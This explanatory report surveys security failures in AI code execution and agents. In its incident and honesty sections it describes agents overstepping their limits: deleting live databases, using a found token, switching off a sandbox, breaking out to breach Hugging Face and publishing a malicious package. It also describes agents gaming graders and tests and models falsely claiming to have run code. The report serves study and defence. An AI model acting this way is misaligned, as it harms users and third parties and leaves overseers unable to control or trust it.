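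Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has had the same weakness. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes how confusion over Git folders let an attacker overwrite files in the user's home folder and thereby run code outside the sandbox. The flaw, which has a severity score of 7.7, affected versions from 2.1.38 until 2.1.163. In February 2026 Check Point had also reported three flaws in Claude Code that a malicious repository could trigger. According to TechRadar's *Security experts flag multiple issues in Claude Code*, they let an attacker run code and steal keys, and Anthropic had fixed all three before the report.

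Files can carry harm out of a hosted sandbox too, when the user downloads them. Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro tested ChatGPT's interpreter in 2024. His *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities* shows that an injected instruction could start a program that kept running in the background and replaced the links in every Word or Excel file the user uploaded. OpenAI's sandbox blocked internet access, and the program stopped when the session ended, but a session could last for hours. The user would then download the altered documents and perhaps email them to colleagues. The shop owner could send customers an order form with a link to a thief's website. Park recommends limiting background programs and checking files for unexpected changes, but reports no fix for this attack.

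### Assumption: a virtual machine protects the computer it runs on

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that works in folders the user connects to it. On a Mac, its local mode ran the agent in a Linux virtual machine that had a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system. Only the virtual machine's administrator account was supposed to use that connection.

On 23 July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI reported that they had made an agent use that connection. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, a flaw in the Linux kernel let the agent become administrator inside the virtual machine. It could then read and write any file the logged-in Mac user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. The researchers had connected one folder to a new session and sent one short message, and no approval prompt appeared. They estimated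 that about 500,000 Mac users with local sessions had been exposed.

Anthropic's design relied on the guest kernel alone to protect the Mac's files, and code inside the virtual machine can attack that kernel directly, so the attack did not require breaking the hypervisor. Sharing only the connected folder with the virtual machine would have kept the rest of the Mac out of reach even after the agent became administrator.

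SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that the Linux developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June. "Zero-day" usually means a flaw without a fix, so the term is a little misleading in a report from late July, although the fix helps only machines that run the updated kernel. Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, calls this a partial mitigation because people who choose to run the agent locally remain exposed unless they tighten the settings.

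### Assumption: filtering is enough

The assumption that a filter can catch dangerous code is the oldest of these and has the longest record of failure. Developers add the PandasAI library to their applications so that users can ask questions about a table in plain English. A model turns each question into Python, and the application runs it. The library checked the code for dangerous operations before it ran.

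While reviewing an internal analytics tool that used the library, NVIDIA's red team found that the check could fail. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* explains that the filter trusted certain libraries, but these had loaded others that it did not trust, and generated code could reach the untrusted libraries through the trusted ones. An attacker only needed to type a question worded so that the model would write the harmful code. Because the application ran that code without isolation, the attacker could run any command on the machine and access whatever the application could.

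Repairing the flaw took a long time:

- **April 2023:** An outside researcher publicly reported a first problem.
- **June 2024:** NVIDIA reported more.
- **July 2024:** The maintainers released changes that stopped the attack NVIDIA had shown them.
- **November 2024:** NVIDIA demonstrated that other ways round the filter remained.
- **February 2025:** CERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates such reports, issued a CVE number.

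The maintainers added a second language model to try to judge whether code is safe, and an optional extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA thinks attackers can get past the model too and recommends the container. Developers who install the library without the extension still rely on a filter. NVIDIA also recommends its own software in the same article. However, it found the flaw in a tool it used itself, and its conclusion is consistent with the general weakness of language filters.

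JavaScript sandboxes have a similar history. The vm2 library runs untrusted JavaScript inside an ordinary program by giving it an imitation of the normal environment. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* describes an escape with the maximum severity score of 10. The vulnerable configuration was the first example in the library's own instructions, so developers who followed them would have been exposed. GitLab reported the flaw privately, and the maintainer quickly released version 3.11.7, which blocks the reported attack. Similarly loose settings can still be dangerous. GitLab, which does not use vm2, advises developers to run untrusted code in a container or a separate process because vm2 has been escaped repeatedly.

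Checks on commands fail in much the same way, as with the Codex flaw in Pillar's list. A presentation at the security conference Black Hat (2026) showed a check in Gemini CLI that recognised only the harmless part of a command while another part ran undetected.

### Reports that vendors declined to treat as vulnerabilities

Amazon, Google and Anthropic each declined to treat at least one of these reports as an ordinary vulnerability to fix, and their positions differ.

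Amazon disputes that there was a defect. Whether that is reasonable depends on what it promised, and a customer who reads "no network access" will probably not expect name lookups to leave the sandbox. Because Amazon does not treat the finding as a defect, it has no CVE number, and software that checks a company's systems for catalogued flaws won't flag it. Customers also won't receive an automatic patch, so each one has to learn about the problem and change modes.

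Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the developer, or get the developer to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing the news site Neowin, reports that Google did not patch the flaws. Pillar answers that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk for these tools. Pillar's argument seems stronger, since developers often use coding agents on projects that other people wrote. OpenAI's flaw also depended on an injected instruction, and OpenAI paid a bounty for a high-severity report. Google may still be right that such attacks are rare, but neither side has published a rate.

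Anthropic closed the Cowork report as "informative" without a direct fix, and The Next Web does not report why. The kernel flaw was in Linux, which Anthropic does not maintain, but the connection to the rest of the Mac was part of Cowork's design. Anthropic moved the default to the cloud, which suggests that it took the risk more seriously than the label implies.

These disagreements partly come from bounty rules written for other kinds of software. OpenAI's programme, for example, excludes reports of code running inside the interpreter, because that is an intended feature. A coding agent that writes a file in its own project is also doing what its designers intended, and the harm comes later from a program that may belong to another company.

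### How much a published flaw proves

A working demonstration proves that an attack was possible on the version the researchers tested. The evidence is strongest when the vendor confirms the flaw. OpenAI confirmed both ChatGPT channels, Cursor's flaws have fixes, and the maintainers of PandasAI and vm2 changed their code. The Vercel finding has less support so far because the public account of Vercel's reply comes from AIR.

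None of these reports shows that criminals used the flaw it describes. The ChatGPT leaks left nothing in the conversation for the victim to notice, and AIR says that everything looked normal from the sandbox's side. A provider might be able to search its own records of name lookups or changes to a package store, but users cannot. The figure of 500,000 comes from Accomplish AI, which found that flaw, and counts people who could have been attacked.

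It is even harder to tell how common such flaws are. One of the few counts is a table in the Black Hat presentation, which lists 26 reports of command injection (ways to get a forbidden command past a tool's checks) in 16 coding tools. Every major vendor appears in it, so the problem isn't limited to small or careless companies. But the table includes only tools in which the researchers found a flaw, and it doesn't show how likely any particular installation is to be vulnerable.

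CVE numbers are a poor substitute for such a count. Only 7 of the 26 reports had one, and 5 of those were not yet public. Claude Code and Amazon's coding tool Kiro each had four reports, but Claude Code received two CVE numbers and Kiro received none. A buyer comparing the tools by CVE numbers would have ranked Claude Code below Kiro, though the difference may come only from how the two companies publish flaws. Vendors also find and fix problems without announcing them, as OpenAI might have done with the name lookups if Check Point had not also reported them.

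Most of those who found these flaws sell security products or services. Pillar's overview promotes a product that watches for files that an agent writes and another program then runs, which is the pattern in most of Pillar's findings. This commercial interest gives little reason to doubt a flaw that the affected product's maker has fixed, but more reason to be cautious about broad conclusions, such as Pillar's prediction that there will be "thousands more to come".

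Researchers also rarely publish failed escape attempts, although these would help show how well a sandbox holds up. ITPro mentions one, in which Vercel's chief technology officer had an open-weight model try to break out of the company's sandbox. The model examined the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to test possible attacks and wrote a program to search for flaws, but it did not get out. Vercel has an interest in reporting this result, just as Pillar has an interest in reporting the escapes it achieves.

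## What the user is shown: unsafe displays and false reports of results

Users usually see the result of a run through another program, such as a web browser, a desktop app or a terminal. That program may execute part of what it receives. An interactive chart, for example, can be a small web page whose code runs on the user's device, outside the sandbox that produced it. The reply also contains the model's account of what it did, which may be wrong.

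OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, separates these two problems in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. It uses "improper output handling" for applications that pass a model's output to another component without checking it properly. Even an accurate chart can run hostile code this way. It uses "overreliance" for people who trust the output too much. They may, for example, believe a line of text that contains no hostile code but reports a test that never took place.

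### How a displayed result can act

Suppose the shop owner asks for an interactive chart in which pointing at a month brings up the delivery notes for its largest orders. The interpreter returns a web page. If the charting program copies each note into the page unchanged, the browser treats any HTML (the language of web pages) in the note as part of the page. A customer could therefore type a script into the delivery note, and the owner's browser would run it, an attack called cross-site scripting. The attack works if the model writes ordinary charting code that fails to treat the note as plain text, even if the model obeys no injected instruction.

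The script has the permissions of the page that contains it. If that page is a file saved on the owner's computer, the script may be able to do little more than contact other websites. On a chat service's page, it could read the conversation and send requests under the user's login.

Output can also do harm without a script. An image can leak data when the browser requests it, as in the earlier example of the hidden delivery note. A link can do the same when the user clicks it, and its label may not match its destination. Many coding agents run in terminals, text windows that treat some sequences of characters as commands to move the cursor or erase text, so output could hide a warning before the user reads it. A returned spreadsheet can also be unsafe, because a cell whose text begins like a formula runs as one when the user opens the file.

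Escaping makes text safe to display when the user is only meant to read it. The application replaces characters that have a special meaning with codes that display them, so a script in a delivery note appears on the screen as text instead of running. The right replacements depend on where the text is going. Escaping a note for a web page won't stop a spreadsheet program from treating it as a formula, so OWASP asks developers to encode output separately for each destination.

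A chat service can't rely on escaping to protect a preview of a web page the model has written, because the page is supposed to run. It can instead put the page in a frame, a window inside the main page. The browser can treat the frame as a separate site, so its scripts can't read the service's login cookies or stored data. The service also decides whether the frame may run scripts, submit forms or open new windows. A content security policy lists the places the page may load images and scripts from or connect to, much like a sandbox's allowlist. The policy generally doesn't stop the page from opening another address in a new window, so the frame's permissions have to cover that.

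### ChatGPT's HTML previews and Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive information. OpenAI first offered it to enterprise customers and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it limits or turns off live web access, images in replies, connections to other services and file downloads, among other features. OpenAI explains on a help page that the mode aims to stop data from leaving the conversation, which is the final stage of a theft. It does not keep injected instructions out of the content the model reads. Users who turn it on lose much of ChatGPT's usefulness and still rely on OpenAI to have found every route by which data could leave.

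Check Point found a flaw that OpenAI had missed in how ChatGPT previews HTML pages inside a conversation. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), a sandboxed frame was supposed to stop the page from reading ChatGPT's cookies or contacting outside servers without the user's consent. ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but the frame's permissions still allowed pop-ups and let them open outside the sandbox. A page could open a pop-up indirectly, and Lockdown Mode's restrictions did not apply to anything inside it.

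An attacker first had to bring the page into the conversation through a malicious prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat. The pop-up could then send the user's messages to the attacker. It could also show a fake ChatGPT update offering malware, which the victim would have to click to download. The theft was easiest in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app, because its built-in browser opened windows without waiting for a click. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that chatting with the malicious GPT was enough to leak messages, with no sign on the screen.

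On 18 September 2026 OpenAI removed the two permissions that had caused the problem. Check Point repeated its test and confirmed that the technique no longer worked. OpenAI made the change on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, so users did not need to install an update.

Parameter Labs published another flaw in the same preview feature a week before Check Point's report. An attacker could share a ChatGPT conversation and send someone the link. If that person opened the preview, a script ran as part of ChatGPT's own site, with access to the victim's logged-in session. The Hacker News calls this an account takeover, which is worse than what Check Point demonstrated. Lockdown Mode already restricted networking in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. If it had also turned off previews, neither attack could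 have started from one, though users would have had to save a page and open it themselves.

### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can preview the website it is building or read documentation. On 29 October 2026 the company Forever Security disclosed flaws in five of these browsers. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* lists three rules that an ordinary browser enforces: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a file opened from the disk cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. Each vendor had loosened its browser's restrictions to make it more useful to the agent, and each product failed to enforce one of the rules.

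| Product | What failed | What an attacker could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A page could pass a hidden command to the agent, which ran it after one keypress from the developer | Start any program with the developer's full access | Fixed on 1 October, without a reply to the researchers |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could choose the address shown in the address bar | Put a fake sign-in form under GitHub's address | Fixed on 13 October, before Forever had filed a report |
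| Claude Desktop | A limit on which files a page could read did not cover the page's background scripts | Read the rest of the disk from one local file | Anthropic declined Forever's report but accepted another company's |
| VS Code | The same limit had the same gap | The same | Microsoft declined the report, and there was no fix by 29 October |
| Codex | There was no such limit | The same | OpenAI had not replied to a report of 27 July, and there was no fix by 29 October |

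To test the file-reading flaws, the researchers disguised a project as a financial report. When the developer asked the assistant to set it up, the assistant offered a link to a page in the project. After a single click, the page collected SSH keys, access tokens and other credentials from the researchers' machine and sent them out, with no visible sign. A developer would have had little reason to suspect the link, because it came from the assistant.

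Anthropic and Microsoft gave the same reason for declining the reports. Their tools ask the developer whether to trust a project folder, and in these attacks the developer has said yes. This is partly reasonable, since a trusted project can often run its own programs during setup anyway. But a developer who agrees to work on a project hasn't knowingly given one of its pages access to every key on the disk. Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, says that these tools are unusable without trusting the project, so everyone clicks "Trust". That is an impression and hasn't been measured, but the vendors' argument depends on developers having a real choice. Anthropic also seems to have been unsure of its position, because it accepted a report that Noma Security filed one day after Forever's.

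The model also made a mistake in the Cursor test. Cursor's sandbox blocked the hidden command at first, but the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The command only opened the calculator, and the attack depended on the model and did not work every time. Weizman says that in other recent research Forever saw agents switch off sandboxes without asking permission. If an agent can switch off its own sandbox, the sandbox protects much less against injection than its settings suggest.

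Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, points out that Forever's report is partly advertising, since the company sells software that monitors AI agents on users' devices. He adds that the technical details are documented well enough to follow. The fixes in Cursor and Copilot also support the findings about those two tools.

Many browsers that models operate are built on Chromium, the open-source software behind several popular browsers, but run versions that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, according to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). An attacker who gets a model to open a page may be able to exploit a flaw that ordinary browsers no longer have.

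### Approval prompts that show the wrong file

Like Copilot's false address bar, some approval prompts could mislead a user who was paying attention. In 2026 the security company Wiz reported that six coding assistants could ask permission to change one file and then change another. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* explains that the cause was the symbolic link, a decades-old kind of file that points to a different file. A malicious repository can contain a link with a harmless name to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. When the agent edits the link, it changes the sensitive file. An attacker could use this to add their own SSH key and get lasting access to the machine.

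In Google's Antigravity, the prompt showed the link's name instead of the file it led to. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning correctly identified the file as a link to Claude's settings, but the prompt left out this information, which the user needed, and showed only a request to edit a project settings file.

Two other tools wrote changes to disk before the user could reject them. Windsurf then showed "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, but rejecting a change only undid it. Amazon Q Developer offered an "Undo" option. Undoing a change restores the file, but an attacker may already have used the access the change gave.

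Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high severity and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. This argument is weaker here than for the built-in browsers, because the prompt wrongly described the edit that the user approved. Anthropic did add a warning around the time of Wiz's report, and current versions of Claude Code determine where a link leads. ITPro reports no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw.

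### Reports of code that never ran

The model's written reply is even less reliable than a prompt, because the scaffolding does not have to check it. A language model can write "I ran the analysis and it confirmed the total" whether or not it has called a tool.

The research organisation Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code, and reported the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and in some conversations it said it had done so on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When a user questioned the claim, o3 tended to defend it with more invented details. The researchers went looking for such conversations, partly with automated agents, so their findings can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would have encountered one.

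Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour in o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. In their example, the user asks for the result of a piece of code and insists that the model carry out every step exactly. They argue that models sometimes claim to have done tasks they cannot do. When a model doesn't write out its reasoning, it is hard to tell whether such a claim is a lie or a confused guess. They say o3-mini's written reasoning often shows an intention to deceive. They think this might result from how OpenAI trained the model to reason about its rules, but they also suggest other explanations and experiments that could distinguish between them.

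A report can also be false when the code really ran. Developers often judge an agent's work by whether a set of automated tests passes, and an agent can make a test pass by changing the test, or by writing a program that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The Decoder reports that METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, examined o3 for three weeks before its release and found that it tried to manipulate its scoring in about 1–2% of test cases. METR did not measure whether o3 then lied to a user, but a developer who sees only "all tests passed" would be misled in much the same way. o3 dates from early 2025, so the rate may be quite different for current models.

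Sometimes a model gives a false report because it has misunderstood its own environment, which may explain why ChatGPT denied sending any data in Check Point's demonstration with the medical GPT. The misleading reports that Replit's coding agent gave after deleting a database are harder to excuse. Outsiders can also cause false reports. Trail of Bits found that prompt injection in a browser could plant false information in the chat history without the user noticing, and the model may later repeat it as its own finding.

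### Checking the account against the run

A log written by the scaffolding, like the one in ChatGPT's activity panel, lets the user check a model's claim to have run a program. The log can record each command, when it ran, which files changed and whether the program ended with an error. If no entry matches the claim, the claim is false. A user with such a log could have immediately disproved o3's claim to have run code on a laptop.

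The log also contains text printed by the program, which the model wrote. A program can print "all tests passed" without testing anything, so a good log separates what the scaffolding recorded from what the program printed. The operator should store the log where the generated code cannot change it, and escape the printed text because the log is also a display. The log should also show where each symbolic link points, since listing only the link's name would make it as misleading as the prompts in Wiz's findings.

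Showing the code helps users check whether the program does what they asked. A user who knows Python could find the line that skips rows with unreadable dates. For users who can't read code, a few fixed checks may be more useful. The scaffolding could count the rows in the shop's spreadsheet before the analysis, require the program to report how many it used, and show both numbers beside the chart. An owner who has never programmed could then see that forty rows were missing, provided the program reported its count accurately. For a coding agent, the developer can keep the original tests outside the folder the agent can change, and run them after it has finished.

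A reproducible run lets someone else repeat the work. The scaffolding saves the code, a copy of the input, the library versions and any starting values for random numbers, then runs everything again in a new environment. If the chart changes, the first result may have depended on something left over from an earlier step. An invented result will usually fail this check, because no code produces it. The check won't catch a mistake in the code, because the second run would skip the same forty rows and draw the same chart.

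### Whether people check

These remedies only help people who use them, and analysts check in different ways. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues gave 22 analysts a prototype that showed AI-generated analyses with the code, plain-English explanations, charts and data tables they could explore. How participants checked an analysis reflected their background in programming and data analysis and the tools they were used to. The study was small and qualitative and predates current coding agents, so it is more useful for deciding what to display than for estimating how many errors people catch.

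The participants also knew they were supposed to check the analysis. The shop owner only wants to know how the business is doing, and has no reason to open the log if the chart looks about right. A warning beside the chart when rows are missing would probably help more than a complete record the owner has to open separately. The warning would have to be rare, though, or the owner may learn to ignore it, as Weizman says developers do with the question about trust.

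## Incident reports: deleted data and actions outside the task

Incident reports describe harm that has already happened, whereas security researchers show what could go wrong with a product. The best-known reports from ordinary use involve no attacker.

### Four accidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

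The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the scaffolding did not enforce it. The agent was also developing the application on the database that held the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would separate the development and live databases and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when a query returned no results. The model generated that explanation on request, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command.

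In the same month Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. When Windows moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. Each file therefore overwrote the one before it, until only the last remained. The new folder was meant to go beside the project folder, so a sandbox that limited writes to the project folder should have blocked the moves. Checking that the new folder existed would also have prevented the loss, and a backup stored elsewhere would have let him recover the files.

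In early 2026, Claude Code deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, had asked the agent to set up a second website in the same Amazon cloud account. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file recording what it manages. He had changed computers and left that file behind, so the agent created duplicates of existing resources. Grigorev asked it to remove the duplicates and then gave it the old file, which listed the whole course platform. The agent had Terraform delete everything listed in the file.

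This destroyed about two and a half years of students' work, along with the database's automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it about a day later. Grigorev largely blamed himself. He turned on deletion protection, put backups where Terraform could not remove them, and began running destructive commands himself.

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported a similar loss. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the software. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage website addresses, but it could also be used to delete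 volumes.

The volume held the live data, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old, so rental companies had to reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails until Railway recovered the data.

### Why small tasks led to large losses

All four agents seem to have had a wrong belief about the system. Gemini CLI treated a missing folder as if it existed, and Cursor treated a live volume as part of the test copy. The loop returns the output of each command, so an agent can correct such a belief, but only if it runs a command that would reveal the mistake and notices the result. An agent that puts all the steps into one program can't check the output between them. Scaffolding could require a fresh check of the target before any command that deletes or overwrites data.

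A command can also affect more than the user intended. In late 2025, a user of Google's Antigravity asked it to clear a project's cache and lost the contents of an entire drive. Many tools, including Terraform, can list what they are about to delete, but the list helps only if a person reads it or a rule rejects unexpected items.

With live credentials, a mistake on the local machine can affect remote systems. A token works for whoever presents it, and its intended purpose doesn't limit its use unless the service enforces that limit. PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent, and Railway could have offered a token limited to managing website addresses.

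Backups can determine whether a business recovers from a mistake within an hour or fails. They have to be stored where no credential available to the agent can delete them. Grigorev and Crane both had backups, but in each case the command that deleted the data also deleted the most recent backups.

An agent can cause a data exposure without needing access to the data itself if someone who has access follows its advice. In March 2026, The Information reported that an agent at Meta had posted advice on an internal forum without its user's approval, and that an employee who followed it exposed sensitive data to colleagues for about two hours.

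### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Developers also run models in test environments with some safeguards switched off to find out what the models can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed from one such test, ExploitGym, in July 2026. In ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a secret value, called a flag. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

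Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access, and OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. But they could install software from an internal package store, which could fetch packages from the internet, and many workloads shared one credential for the store. The store ran Artifactory, and Check Point later found that ChatGPT's containers could exchange messages through the same product.

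#### From May to early July

The behaviour began in training, two months before the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet but could not reach the Google Drive files it needed. It tried to reach the internet through the store, failed, and happened to leave a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. By 26 May agents were using a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over the store.

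OpenAI had several chances to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as an account of warnings that the company missed or did not act on. The main ones were these:

| Date | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the board |
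| 27 June | A security tool reported that something was scanning the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had taken it over | OpenAI revoked credentials, repaired the known flaw and rebuilt the store, then restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its own data |
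| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of the store's credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

Rebuilding the store erased the message board. Agents in the new tests set up another on 8 July, using a different feature of the store.

#### The attack

Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, that they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

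Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way, so they put much of their joint effort into finding a way to deceive the grader.

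The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. They went on to attack another company, which did not raise their score.

The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might store records of earlier test runs. On 9 July, agents took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing, first to read files on its servers and then to run commands there. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part.

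According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's cloud services and internal messaging, and copied some private evaluation data into public datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

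OpenAI did not stop the attack. A large share of the agents stopped simultaneously early on 12 July, though METR could not establish why, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents then returned to OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. That day, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access.

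#### What the agents wrote about it

In their written reasoning, which OpenAI and METR could read, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it", while others refused. In one exchange, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed the email as social engineering, although both were working from a sandbox that agents had broken into. METR found that such concerns seldom changed what the agents did. A search of all METR's transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

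OpenAI's account of the motive emphasises agents looking for solutions online, while METR thinks most wanted to learn how the grader worked. METR had a model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or earlier runs, so most apparently wanted both. METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

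Neither company alleges malice. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously while it mapped what it could do (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face still had to treat the intrusion as an attack because its staff could not have known this at the time.

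#### The missing controls

OpenAI had systems that monitor models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not use them during these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring.

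Isolation also failed, because every sandbox depended on a package store that could reach the internet. OpenAI afterwards removed the store from this research environment and required a microVM for every workload there. Under its revised procedures, staff should respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Anthropic's tests and three real organisations

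OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of them. Four of those runs affected the same organisation, and the other two affected two others, one each.

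All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the environment. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break out of its environment.

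In the first incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and attacked it. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

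In the second, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude needed an email address to open an account, and it tried to get money for a phone number before finding an email provider that did not require one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

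Early in that run, Claude had reasoned that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, inferred that the target was real and stopped.

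Anthropic says that properly checking the network paths before the tests and watching the logs as they ran could have prevented this, but nobody did either. A prompt that stated which systems were off limits might also have helped. None of the three affected organisations had raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the intrusion.

The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs in which it gave agents live internet access on purpose. The actions occurred in 10 of the runs. Claude's false belief that it had no internet access therefore can't explain every case in which an agent acts outside its task.

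### Configuration or behaviour?

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to do what its developers want. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, also attributes them to misconfigured test environments, but an AI system generated that summary, so it is hardly an independent judgement. OpenAI, by contrast, calls its agents' actions misaligned and also admits failures of security and response.

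The facts support Anthropic's view fairly well. The company asked a model to attack a target, told it that it could not reach anything outside the simulation, and then connected it to the internet. A human tester with the same briefing might have made the same mistake, at least at first. Blocking internet access would have prevented all three incidents without any change to the models.

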